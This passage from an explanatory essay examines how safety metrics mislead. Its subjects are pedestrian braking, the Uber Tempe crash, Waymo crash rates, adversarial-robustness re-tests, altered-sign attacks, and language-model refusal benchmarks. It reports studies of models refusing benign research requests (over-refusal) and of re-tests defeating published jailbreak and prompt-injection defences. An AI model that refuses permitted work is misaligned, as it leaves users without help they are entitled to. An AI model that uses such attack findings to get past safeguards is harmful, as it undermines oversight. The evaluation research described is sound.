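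Three SUVs cannot represent all cars, and the collision rates come from a deliberately difficult mix of conditions. But the experiment shows that a test with one standard mannequin can miss failures that depend on a pedestrian's appearance. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin, which would make good scores less informative about real pedestrians.

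### Newer field results and the US standard

A much larger dataset shows a smaller benefit. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The resulting report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found that pedestrian emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%, while ordinary emergency braking reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%.

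A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), estimates reductions of 8.5% in injury crashes and 10.0% in fatal or serious ones, though the second estimate has a very wide margin of error. Cicchino's main estimate for pedestrian injury crashes was 30%, with an interval of 17% to 40%, so chance in her sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap. PARTS included cyclists and a wider range of models, and either could lower the average. Both studies support the claim that pedestrian braking prevents some crashes, but the claim that it prevents a quarter of them is specific to the cars and crashes in Cicchino's study.

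The US government has tried to require testing in the difficult conditions. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires pedestrian braking on new cars and light trucks, with tests in daylight and darkness. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that systems must brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph. The standard therefore covers darkness, where Cicchino found no benefit, but not the fastest roads.

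The automatic emergency braking standard was due to apply to major carmakers from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. A carmakers' lawsuit against the standard was still on hold in April 2026.

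### The Tempe crash

Emergency braking assists a human driver, but a self-driving car has to handle pedestrians itself. A 2018 crash showed that such a car can detect someone in good time and still hit them. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel.

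The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019. The report reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached her at about 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
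| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown | Either stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car starts to slow and sounds an alert |

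Each time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new, stationary object. When it did treat an object as moving, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

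Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had programmed it to slow gradually in that situation rather than brake as hard as it could. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

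At 45 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 29 metres. Herzberg was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her, and about 22 metres away when the software recognised that she was in the car's path.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a test that counted any detection, whatever its label, would have scored this approach as a success. The claim that the car will stop for a pedestrian it detects was still false, because stopping also required a stable classification, a correct prediction and permission to brake. Better recall would not have added to the five seconds of warning the software already had. The fourth premise, that the measured property governs harm, had failed.

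The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The operator's role matters for responsibility, but a claim that the software itself could avoid pedestrians would have been false even if she had been watching the road.

### Crash rates for driverless cars

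Once driverless cars carry passengers, their operators can count crashes directly instead of inferring them from detector scores. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, did this for 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They compared the crashes Waymo had to report to NHTSA with human crash rates from police data in the same areas. They limited the human data to passenger vehicles on similar roads, adjusted it for where Waymo's cars drive, and allowed for injury crashes that people never report to the police. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

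Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The second figure is based on only a handful of crashes. Deaths are even rarer, at roughly one per 74 million miles of US driving, so the comparison can't establish a lower death rate.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that a driverless car should be at least as safe overall as a human driver, but argue that this is not enough. One of their concerns is the baseline. The average human-driven car in their example is 12 years old and lacks modern safety features. Suppose such cars have 100 crashes over a given distance, while newer cars with emergency braking have 80 with human drivers and 90 with a computer driving. The operator can truthfully claim 10% fewer crashes than average,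 even though the newer cars crash more with the computer driving than with humans. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

Their example is hypothetical, and the available evidence suggests it does not explain Waymo's results. In a 2024 study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo with human-driven cars in general and with recent human-driven models. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than those for the recent models.

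Koopman and Widen's other main concern is that a lower total can hide a higher risk for one group. They imagine cars that halve road deaths, but everyone still killed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Someone who cares only about total deaths could reasonably prefer those cars. Koopman and Widen doubt that the public would, and think a pattern of harm that a design change could prevent needs fixing even if the total has fallen. This is partly a disagreement about values, but a fall in the total number of people hurt also does not imply that nobody faces a greater risk than before.

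Breaking the total down by type of victim helps show whether risk has shifted from passengers to people on foot, and Waymo's figures for pedestrians give no sign that it has. They don't rule out a greater risk for a small group of pedestrians in an unusual situation. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department reported interference from driverless taxis. Nobody could definitively show that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but blocking a fire engine puts the people waiting for it at risk.

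In another case, a driverless taxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with them trapped underneath. In a crash rate, this counts as one injury crash, just as it would if the taxi had stayed stopped.

### Passing stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its lights flashing. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta, and Waymo announced a software recall in December.

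Waymo replied that nobody had been injured and that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which is equivalent to the 92% reduction. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also acknowledged that the cars should behave better around school buses.

The low crash rate and the violations are compatible. None of the 19 passes injured anyone, so they didn't change the injury rate. A safety case based only on that rate would have missed the problem, and on this point the violations support Koopman and Widen.

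The 19 violations do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous around school buses than human drivers, who also pass them illegally. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and what share it passed illegally. Nineteen violations would be a rate of 1.9% if Waymo's cars encountered 1,000 stopped buses, but 19% if they encountered 100. Even a rate below the human one would not necessarily excuse the fault, since a software change can correct it across the whole fleet. NHTSA can order a recall over a specific dangerous behaviour and, as Koopman and Widen point out, has not historically considered a vehicle's overall crash record in such decisions.

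## What adversarial accuracy shows about attacks not yet tried

An attacker deliberately searches for inputs on which a system fails, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that the system will withstand an attack. Researchers therefore measure adversarial accuracy, but this figure covers only the attacks in the test. Developers who cite it usually want to claim that the model would also withstand attacks nobody has tried yet.

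That stronger claim is about robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which no allowed alteration causes an error:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{inputs classified correctly under every allowed alteration}}{\text{all inputs tested}}$$

The test's rules define which alterations are allowed. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 levels under this limit, so a single photograph has up to about 10^3,780 allowed versions, of which an attack tries a tiny fraction.

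Adding another attack to the test can only lower adversarial accuracy or leave it unchanged, so adversarial accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy and may be higher.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A causes errors on 300 of those 900, and attack B also causes errors on 300. Only 100 images are in both groups, so together the attacks cause errors on 300 + 300 − 100 = 500 images.

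Accuracy under A alone = (900 − 300) / 1,000 = 60%.
Accuracy under B alone = (900 − 300) / 1,000 = 60%.
Accuracy under both = (900 − 500) / 1,000 = 40%.

A tester who ran only one of the attacks, or who ran both and averaged the scores, would report 60%. An image should count as a success only if it withstands both attacks, and 40% of these images do. A third attack might defeat more of them, so robust accuracy on these images could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Because attacks establish only an upper bound on robust accuracy, they can't provide the lower bound that a safety claim needs.

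### Re-tests of published defences

A network's accuracy can be much higher against attacks already tried than against those not yet tried. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each category. They reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on a network that reads handwritten digits from about 95% to under 0.5%. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner published new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

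In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Each defence's developers had argued that it would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The re-tests defeated six completely and one partly.

Most of the attacks in the original tests repeatedly calculated which small change to the image would most increase the model's error, then made that change. Seven of the nine defences disrupted this calculation, for example by adding randomness or by converting colour values into coarse steps. The attacks then failed to find images that would fool the model, although such images still existed. The testers had counted an image as robust whenever the search failed. This violates the second of the five premises, that the metric reflects the property it names.

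Sometimes the original results already showed that a reported accuracy was too high. One defence, thermometer encoding, had 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model, but only 67% against attack images prepared on a different model. An attacker with full access can do everything a less informed one can, so the 80% had to be an overestimate, and accuracy fell to 30% in the re-test.

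Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the published scores of the other two defences. Both used adversarial training, in which the model is taught to correctly classify altered images generated during training. The better of the two had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, far lower than the figures published for some other defences.

Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for a particular defence after learning how it works. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past them all. The table gives examples from both re-tests. Its rows are not comparable because the defences were tested on different images, with different limits on the alterations.

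| Re-test | Defence | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Resize and pad each image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | PixelDefend: clean up each image before classifying it | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| 2020 | k-winners-take-all: pass on only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
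| 2020 | Combine several deliberately different models | 48.4% | 0% |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes: combine models trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
| 2020 | Mixup inference: blend each image with others | about 57% | 43.9% |

The model in the last row scored 43.9% with the blending defence and 42.5% without it, so almost all its robustness came from how its developers had trained it.

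The defense that combines different models shows how far a score can depend on the tester's effort. Its developers stopped the attack after ten steps and reported 48.4% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues made the steps larger, accuracy fell to 26%. More steps brought it to 10%, and repeating the attack from different starting points to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack eventually reduced it to zero. Each figure is a correct adversarial accuracy for the same model.

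Other developers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence, or had designed the attack to increase a quantity that could rise without the model making a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to do better. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a range of ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences would fail in general, but they did not drop any that proved hard to beat. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with language models. They re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and hidden malicious instructions, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

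### Standard attack suites

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and the result depends on the expert. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a minimum test that anyone can run. The test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no adjustment, and counts an image as a success for the model only if all four fail. For 48 of the 49 published models tested, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those. For the remaining model, it was within 0.03 points of the published figure.

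The variety of attacks matters more than their number. One version of the k-winners-take-all defence, which classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, was tested with four attacks. One attack caused no additional errors, so a tester who relied on it alone would have reported 79.28% accuracy under attack. The most effective attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and all four together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% the developers had reported.

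Even 18.50% was probably far too high. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another version of the same defence to 0.16% with an attack designed for it. They argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. A standard suite prevents developers from choosing a weak attack, but its score is still only an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

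RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack flags a score as suspiciously high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a model published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 held first place on CIFAR-10 in mid-2026. Its published score is about 74%. The fifth-placed model, from 2023, has 70.69% in Codesota's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a partial copy of the scores from April 2026.

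Those figures show progress, since the adversarially trained model that held up in the 2018 re-test scores 44% under AutoAttack with the same limit on alterations. But the best model on the leaderboard still misclassifies at least a quarter of these small photographs, either unaltered or after a change a person would barely notice.

### Certified robustness

Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy requires proof that no allowed alteration can change the model's answer. Certification methods do this by calculating how far the model's internal scores could move under any allowed alteration. Suppose the calculation shows that the score for "stop sign" can't fall below 4.1 and that no other category can score above 3.6. The model will then answer "stop sign" under every attack within the limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

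The calculation has to err on the side of caution. If it shows only that "stop sign" stays above 3.4, the two ranges overlap and there is no proof, although the model may well be robust on that image. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with both a correct answer and a proof, therefore never exceeds robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{adversarial accuracy}$$

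A model for reading handwritten digits that Croce and Hein tested shows why both limits are useful. Its developers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were safe from any allowed alteration, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that leaves only 64 in doubt. More attacks could lower the measured accuracy slightly, but no allowed attack can lower it below 93.32%.

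This model classified 98.38% of unaltered digits correctly, only about one point less than a standard network. Photographs are much harder. In 2023, Müller and colleagues certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 images with the usual limit of 8 steps, but their model classified only about 52% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for a standard network.

The guarantee applies to one trained model, the images someone has checked, and one kind of alteration. Retraining the model invalidates the guarantee. For a new image, the operator has to run the calculation again or treat the certified share as an estimate based on the test set.

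The largest limitation is that a certificate covers only one kind of alteration. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but usually counts as a large change under rules that limit how much each colour value may change. A certificate for changes of up to 8 steps would not normally cover that shift. It also would not cover rain, glare, or a sticker on the sign. Even a perfect certificate for every photograph of a stop sign would not help a car at a junction where the sign has fallen over.

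### What a realistic attacker would do

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only slightly. The papers usually cited security as the justification, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product in which an attacker would have to keep the alteration too small for people to notice. They found no compelling example.

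Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer writes a new email rather than slightly changing a random existing one. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. High adversarial accuracy does not protect against any of these attacks.

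An attacker can also leave the input alone and wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this easier. Take an undefended model that classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly and none of the altered ones, and an adversarially trained model that scores 87% and 44%. If a share *p* of all inputs comes from attackers who use small alterations, the defended model makes fewer mistakes only when

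$$0.87(1-p) + 0.44p > 0.95(1-p)$$

which means that *p* has to be above about 15%. The calculation treats every mistake as equally costly. If a mistake that an attacker chooses does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the defended model becomes the better choice once attackers supply about 2% of inputs. The decision depends on who will attack and what the errors cost, and adversarial accuracy contains no information about either.

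Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper, disagrees with some of this argument and explains why in a separate section. He thinks an ordinary test set is often a poor guide to security as well, because attackers can exploit some errors repeatedly or use the same altered input against many models. He thinks testers should try to reproduce the conditions in which people will use the system, which will rarely involve either no attackers or only attackers.

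### Altered signs in a simulated car

Testing only a finite number of attacks makes a model look more robust than it is. But people can also overestimate the danger of an attack, because fooling a classifier may not lead to an accident or other harm. The evidence comes mostly from studies of altered traffic signs.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined how published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors affect a whole driving system. They printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from the road, 4 to 45 metres away. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance, and fed those miss rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes.

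The five pairings of attack and detector had success rates between 5.2% and 71.2% when measured on the detector alone, but none of them made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph in conditions where it stopped properly for an unaltered sign. The attacks worked best at long range, before the car needed to detect the sign. At 30 mph it could stop in about 15 metres. One attack fooled its detector in about half of cases overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames. That was enough for the tracker to register the sign before the car had to brake.

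The most successful attack also shows a problem with the metric. The attack's 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres that detector never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time. The attack therefore added about 5 percentage points, and most of its apparent success came from the detector's poor performance at long range.

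The reassuring result came from a simulation in which the detector missed the sign at random, frame by frame. If real misses occur in consecutive frames, as they can with pedestrians, the tracker would lose the sign more easily. The result also depended on the car's braking and tracker settings. With gentler braking at 35 mph, one of the published attacks caused violations in 20% of simulation runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

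Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole driving system, focusing on the distances that determine whether the car stops. The redesigned attacks caused violations in about 70% of runs on average. For one detector, the average success rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations rose from none to between 10% and 100% of runs, depending on speed. The detector-level success rate was therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous the attack had become.

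Even without redesign, one of the original attacks caused the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. The attack is a pattern that hides its wearer from detectors when printed on a T-shirt. The collision rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. These results therefore don't support the claim that attacks on detectors have no effect on driving, or the claim that fooling a detector always causes a crash.

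### Altered signs and commercial cars

Simulated cars use research software, so these attacks may not work on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from leading brands, all from 2023 or 2024. They drove each car at 5 mph past altered stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure, and checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the altered signs using public research models and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars.

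The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign recognition, they worked on all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred the same attacks between research models. Using that average to estimate the danger to cars on sale would have overestimated it several times over, at least for these four cars.

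One explanation is that three of the four car models remembered a sign after seeing it for as little as one second, and still remembered it a minute after the researchers had hidden it. An attack that keeps a sign off the display of such a car has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car display a fake sign has to work only once.

Suppose a car has five separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 50%, independently of the others.

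Chance of hiding a real sign = 0.5^5 ≈ 3%.
Chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

The usual metric scores both attacks at 50%, which greatly overstates the danger from the first and greatly understates the danger from the second.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without sign memory withstood every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attacks may not have transferred from the research models to most of the commercial ones.

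The tests were also small, with only three attempts for each combination. Three failures are compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 63%, although 84 failures in 90 attempts overall make a high average rate very unlikely for these attacks. The results also give only an upper limit on the cars' robustness, because the tests used just three existing attack methods, prepared without knowledge of the cars' software. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

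Neither result measures harm. Wang and colleagues recorded what the car displayed, and a driver who can see the road may stop at a junction whatever the display shows. A car that brakes or changes speed by itself in response to signs would be more exposed.

### Small alterations as a research problem

Researchers have good reasons to keep studying small alterations, even if few attackers would limit themselves to them. A small enough change leaves the correct answer the same, so a computer can score huge numbers of altered images without anyone relabeling them. A larger change may turn a 3 into an 8, and then a person has to decide the right answer. Fixed rules about which changes are allowed also let research groups compare their methods, and one successful attack refutes a claim that a model is robust within those rules.

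Gilmer and colleagues accept that these alterations are worth studying for reasons other than security. They recall that Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed the test as a toy problem, hoping its solutions would also work elsewhere. Goodfellow still considers work on it useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and thinks security may benefit later.

By 2018, defences had not carried over well to attacks outside the rules they were designed for. The best defence for handwritten digits came from adversarial training, and nobody had broken it within its rules. Gilmer and colleagues went outside them by drawing a straight line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit easy to read. They typically needed six tries to find a line that made the model misclassify the digit. When they altered only the background around the digits, accuracy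 fell to zero. The defence has lasted much better against attacks within the original rules, and AutoAttack still left it with 88.5% accuracy two years later.

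## What refusal rates show about harm

Developers of language models cite refusal rates as evidence that a model will not help people do harm. Even if testers count every refusal correctly, the rate may not support that claim. It may mix several kinds of behaviour and so not measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, or refusing the requests may do little to prevent harm.

### Whether HarmBench measures one property

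*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of construct validity, under which the property a score is said to measure must exist and differences in that property must cause differences in the scores. The researchers looked for one such property, a general tendency to decline dangerous or forbidden requests, in the results of HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for harmful behaviour.

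The results come from HELM Safety, a leaderboard with data hosted by Stanford University. Four of its datasets might measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. These tests are saturated: they no longer separate the models, although they might still expose a much weaker one. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, had enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues analysed how 81 models responded to 398 of its items.

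Of these items, 199 are direct requests for something harmful, 99 are harmful requests placed inside a longer scenario, and 100 are requests for copyrighted text. Suppose model A passes all 298 direct and scenario items but fails every copyright item, while model B passes every copyright item and 198 of the other 298.

Score of A = 298 / 398 = 75%.
Score of B = (100 + 198) / 398 = 75%.

A buyer who compared only the scores would not know that B had failed 100 of the harmful requests and A none.

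To find out whether real models differ in this way, Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It looks for latent dimensions, which are scales that nobody observes directly but that would explain the pattern of passes and failures. With one dimension, each model has a single position θ, and the chance that it passes an item is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

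where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates models. If one tendency to refuse explains the results, a single position per model should predict them about as well as several. The main alternative gave each model three positions, for direct requests, requests in a scenario, and copyright.

The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each version to the rest, and scored its predictions of the hidden ones. The score was log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the version gave to the true outcome. Lower is better. Over five random splits, the best one-dimensional version averaged 0.322 and the three-dimensional version averaged 0.258. The three-dimensional version scored better on every split. This means the typical probability given to the true outcome rose from 72% to 77%.

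HarmBench's overall score therefore mixes different behaviours, but it is still informative. A forecaster who knew only that models pass 67% of items would have a log-loss of about 0.63, so one dimension and the items' difficulties already account for most of the improvement over that baseline. Models' positions on direct requests and on requests in a scenario correlated closely (0.785). Their positions on copyright correlated less closely with the other two (0.451 and 0.603). Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it has memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions predicted only slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). For these models, treating the score on the remaining items as a measure of one tendency to refuse loses little accuracy.

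A score that mixes different kinds of items can also distort comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability and found that 13 items had different pass rates between the developers. Only one item differed when they matched the models separately on each kind of item. Matching on the overall score may have created most of these differences, though matching models so closely can also hide real ones.

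The 81 models are not a random sample, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other. Two language models judged the responses, and a response passed only if both gave it full marks. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method. They reject a single dimension but do not establish how many there are. The other three datasets were saturated, so they had no second measure of refusal to compare with HarmBench. Google supported the work and employs three of the eight authors.

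### Refusing dangerous requests but not harmless ones

Even a score that measured a single tendency to refuse would not show whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 141 prompts about designing proteins on a computer, grouped into 47 sets of three. Each set repeats the same task with three different targets: a human protein ("benign"), a protein from a serious pathogen ("borderline"), and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls ("dual-use", meaning that the work could serve research or misuse). In May 2026, each of 19 models responded to every prompt five times.

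Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time and Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6%. To see whether models distinguish between the prompts, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

$$J = \text{share of dual-use prompts refused} - \text{share of benign prompts refused}$$

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, including one that refuses everything or nothing. The last two columns below show results with the dual-use prompts replaced by 15 control prompts that explicitly ask for help with something harmful.

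| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign | Dual-use | J | Control | J with control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 10.7% | 0.06 |
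| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but hardly distinguishes between benign and dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but has the highest J. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, almost entirely because the newer version refused more benign prompts. The higher rate was not a sign of better safety on this test, since both versions refused every dual-use prompt.

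J depends on the assumption that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is doubtful. Weidener and colleagues sorted prompts by the target's entry in public databases, not by what the user wanted to do. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could be a first step towards an antidote or a diagnostic test. By design, these prompts keep a legitimate research context. Weidener and colleagues concede that only expert review could show which refusals were justified, but J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success.

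The case for refusing the control prompts is stronger, since they have no protective or medical purpose. Calculating J with them instead raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.13 to 0.92 and lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.38 to 0.06. The choice of prompts can therefore determine whether a model looks careful or careless. The finding about Claude Opus holds with either set, because both versions also refused all the control prompts.

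J also treats refusing a benign request and answering a dangerous one as equally bad, so, like adversarial accuracy, it can't show on its own which model is better. Grok 4.20 answered 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and refused 3.0% of the benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered none and refused 33.3%. If users sent equal numbers of both kinds, and the dual-use requests were in fact dangerous, Opus would be the better choice if answering a dangerous request were more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing a benign one (0.303 / 0.183). With 1,000 benign requests for every dangerous one, the threshold would be about 1,700 times.

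The authors all work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and treat refusals as a practical problem because one refusal can stop an automated research pipeline. That may make them more alert to unnecessary refusals than to dangerous answers. It doesn't invalidate their counts, and they have published the main prompts, their code and the classified results for others to check. They withheld the control prompts for safety.

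The refusal rates describe a service under particular instructions, not necessarily the model itself. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in a similar way, which suggests that the service used a few standard responses and possibly a separate filter. When the researchers tried four other sets of background instructions in a smaller test of five models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

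### Partial answers

Scoring each response as a refusal or an answer also hides partial compliance, in which the model helps with the task but leaves out important parts and adds warnings. Weidener and colleagues counted these responses separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts, complied partially with 64.3%, and complied fully with 16.2%. DeepSeek R1 refused none but complied only partially with 36.2%. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least a tenth of them.

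A partial answer could be a complete procedure with a disclaimer, or it could redirect the user to something harmless. Weidener and colleagues did not analyse what the partial answers contained, so their results can't show how many were dangerous. Counting them all as failures to refuse would overstate the danger if most were harmless, and counting them as safe because they contain warnings could understate it.

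### Refusing harmless requests

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over-refusal is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts it answers with unsafe content. Comparing the two can help show whether models that refuse too much are at least safer against harmful requests.

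| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

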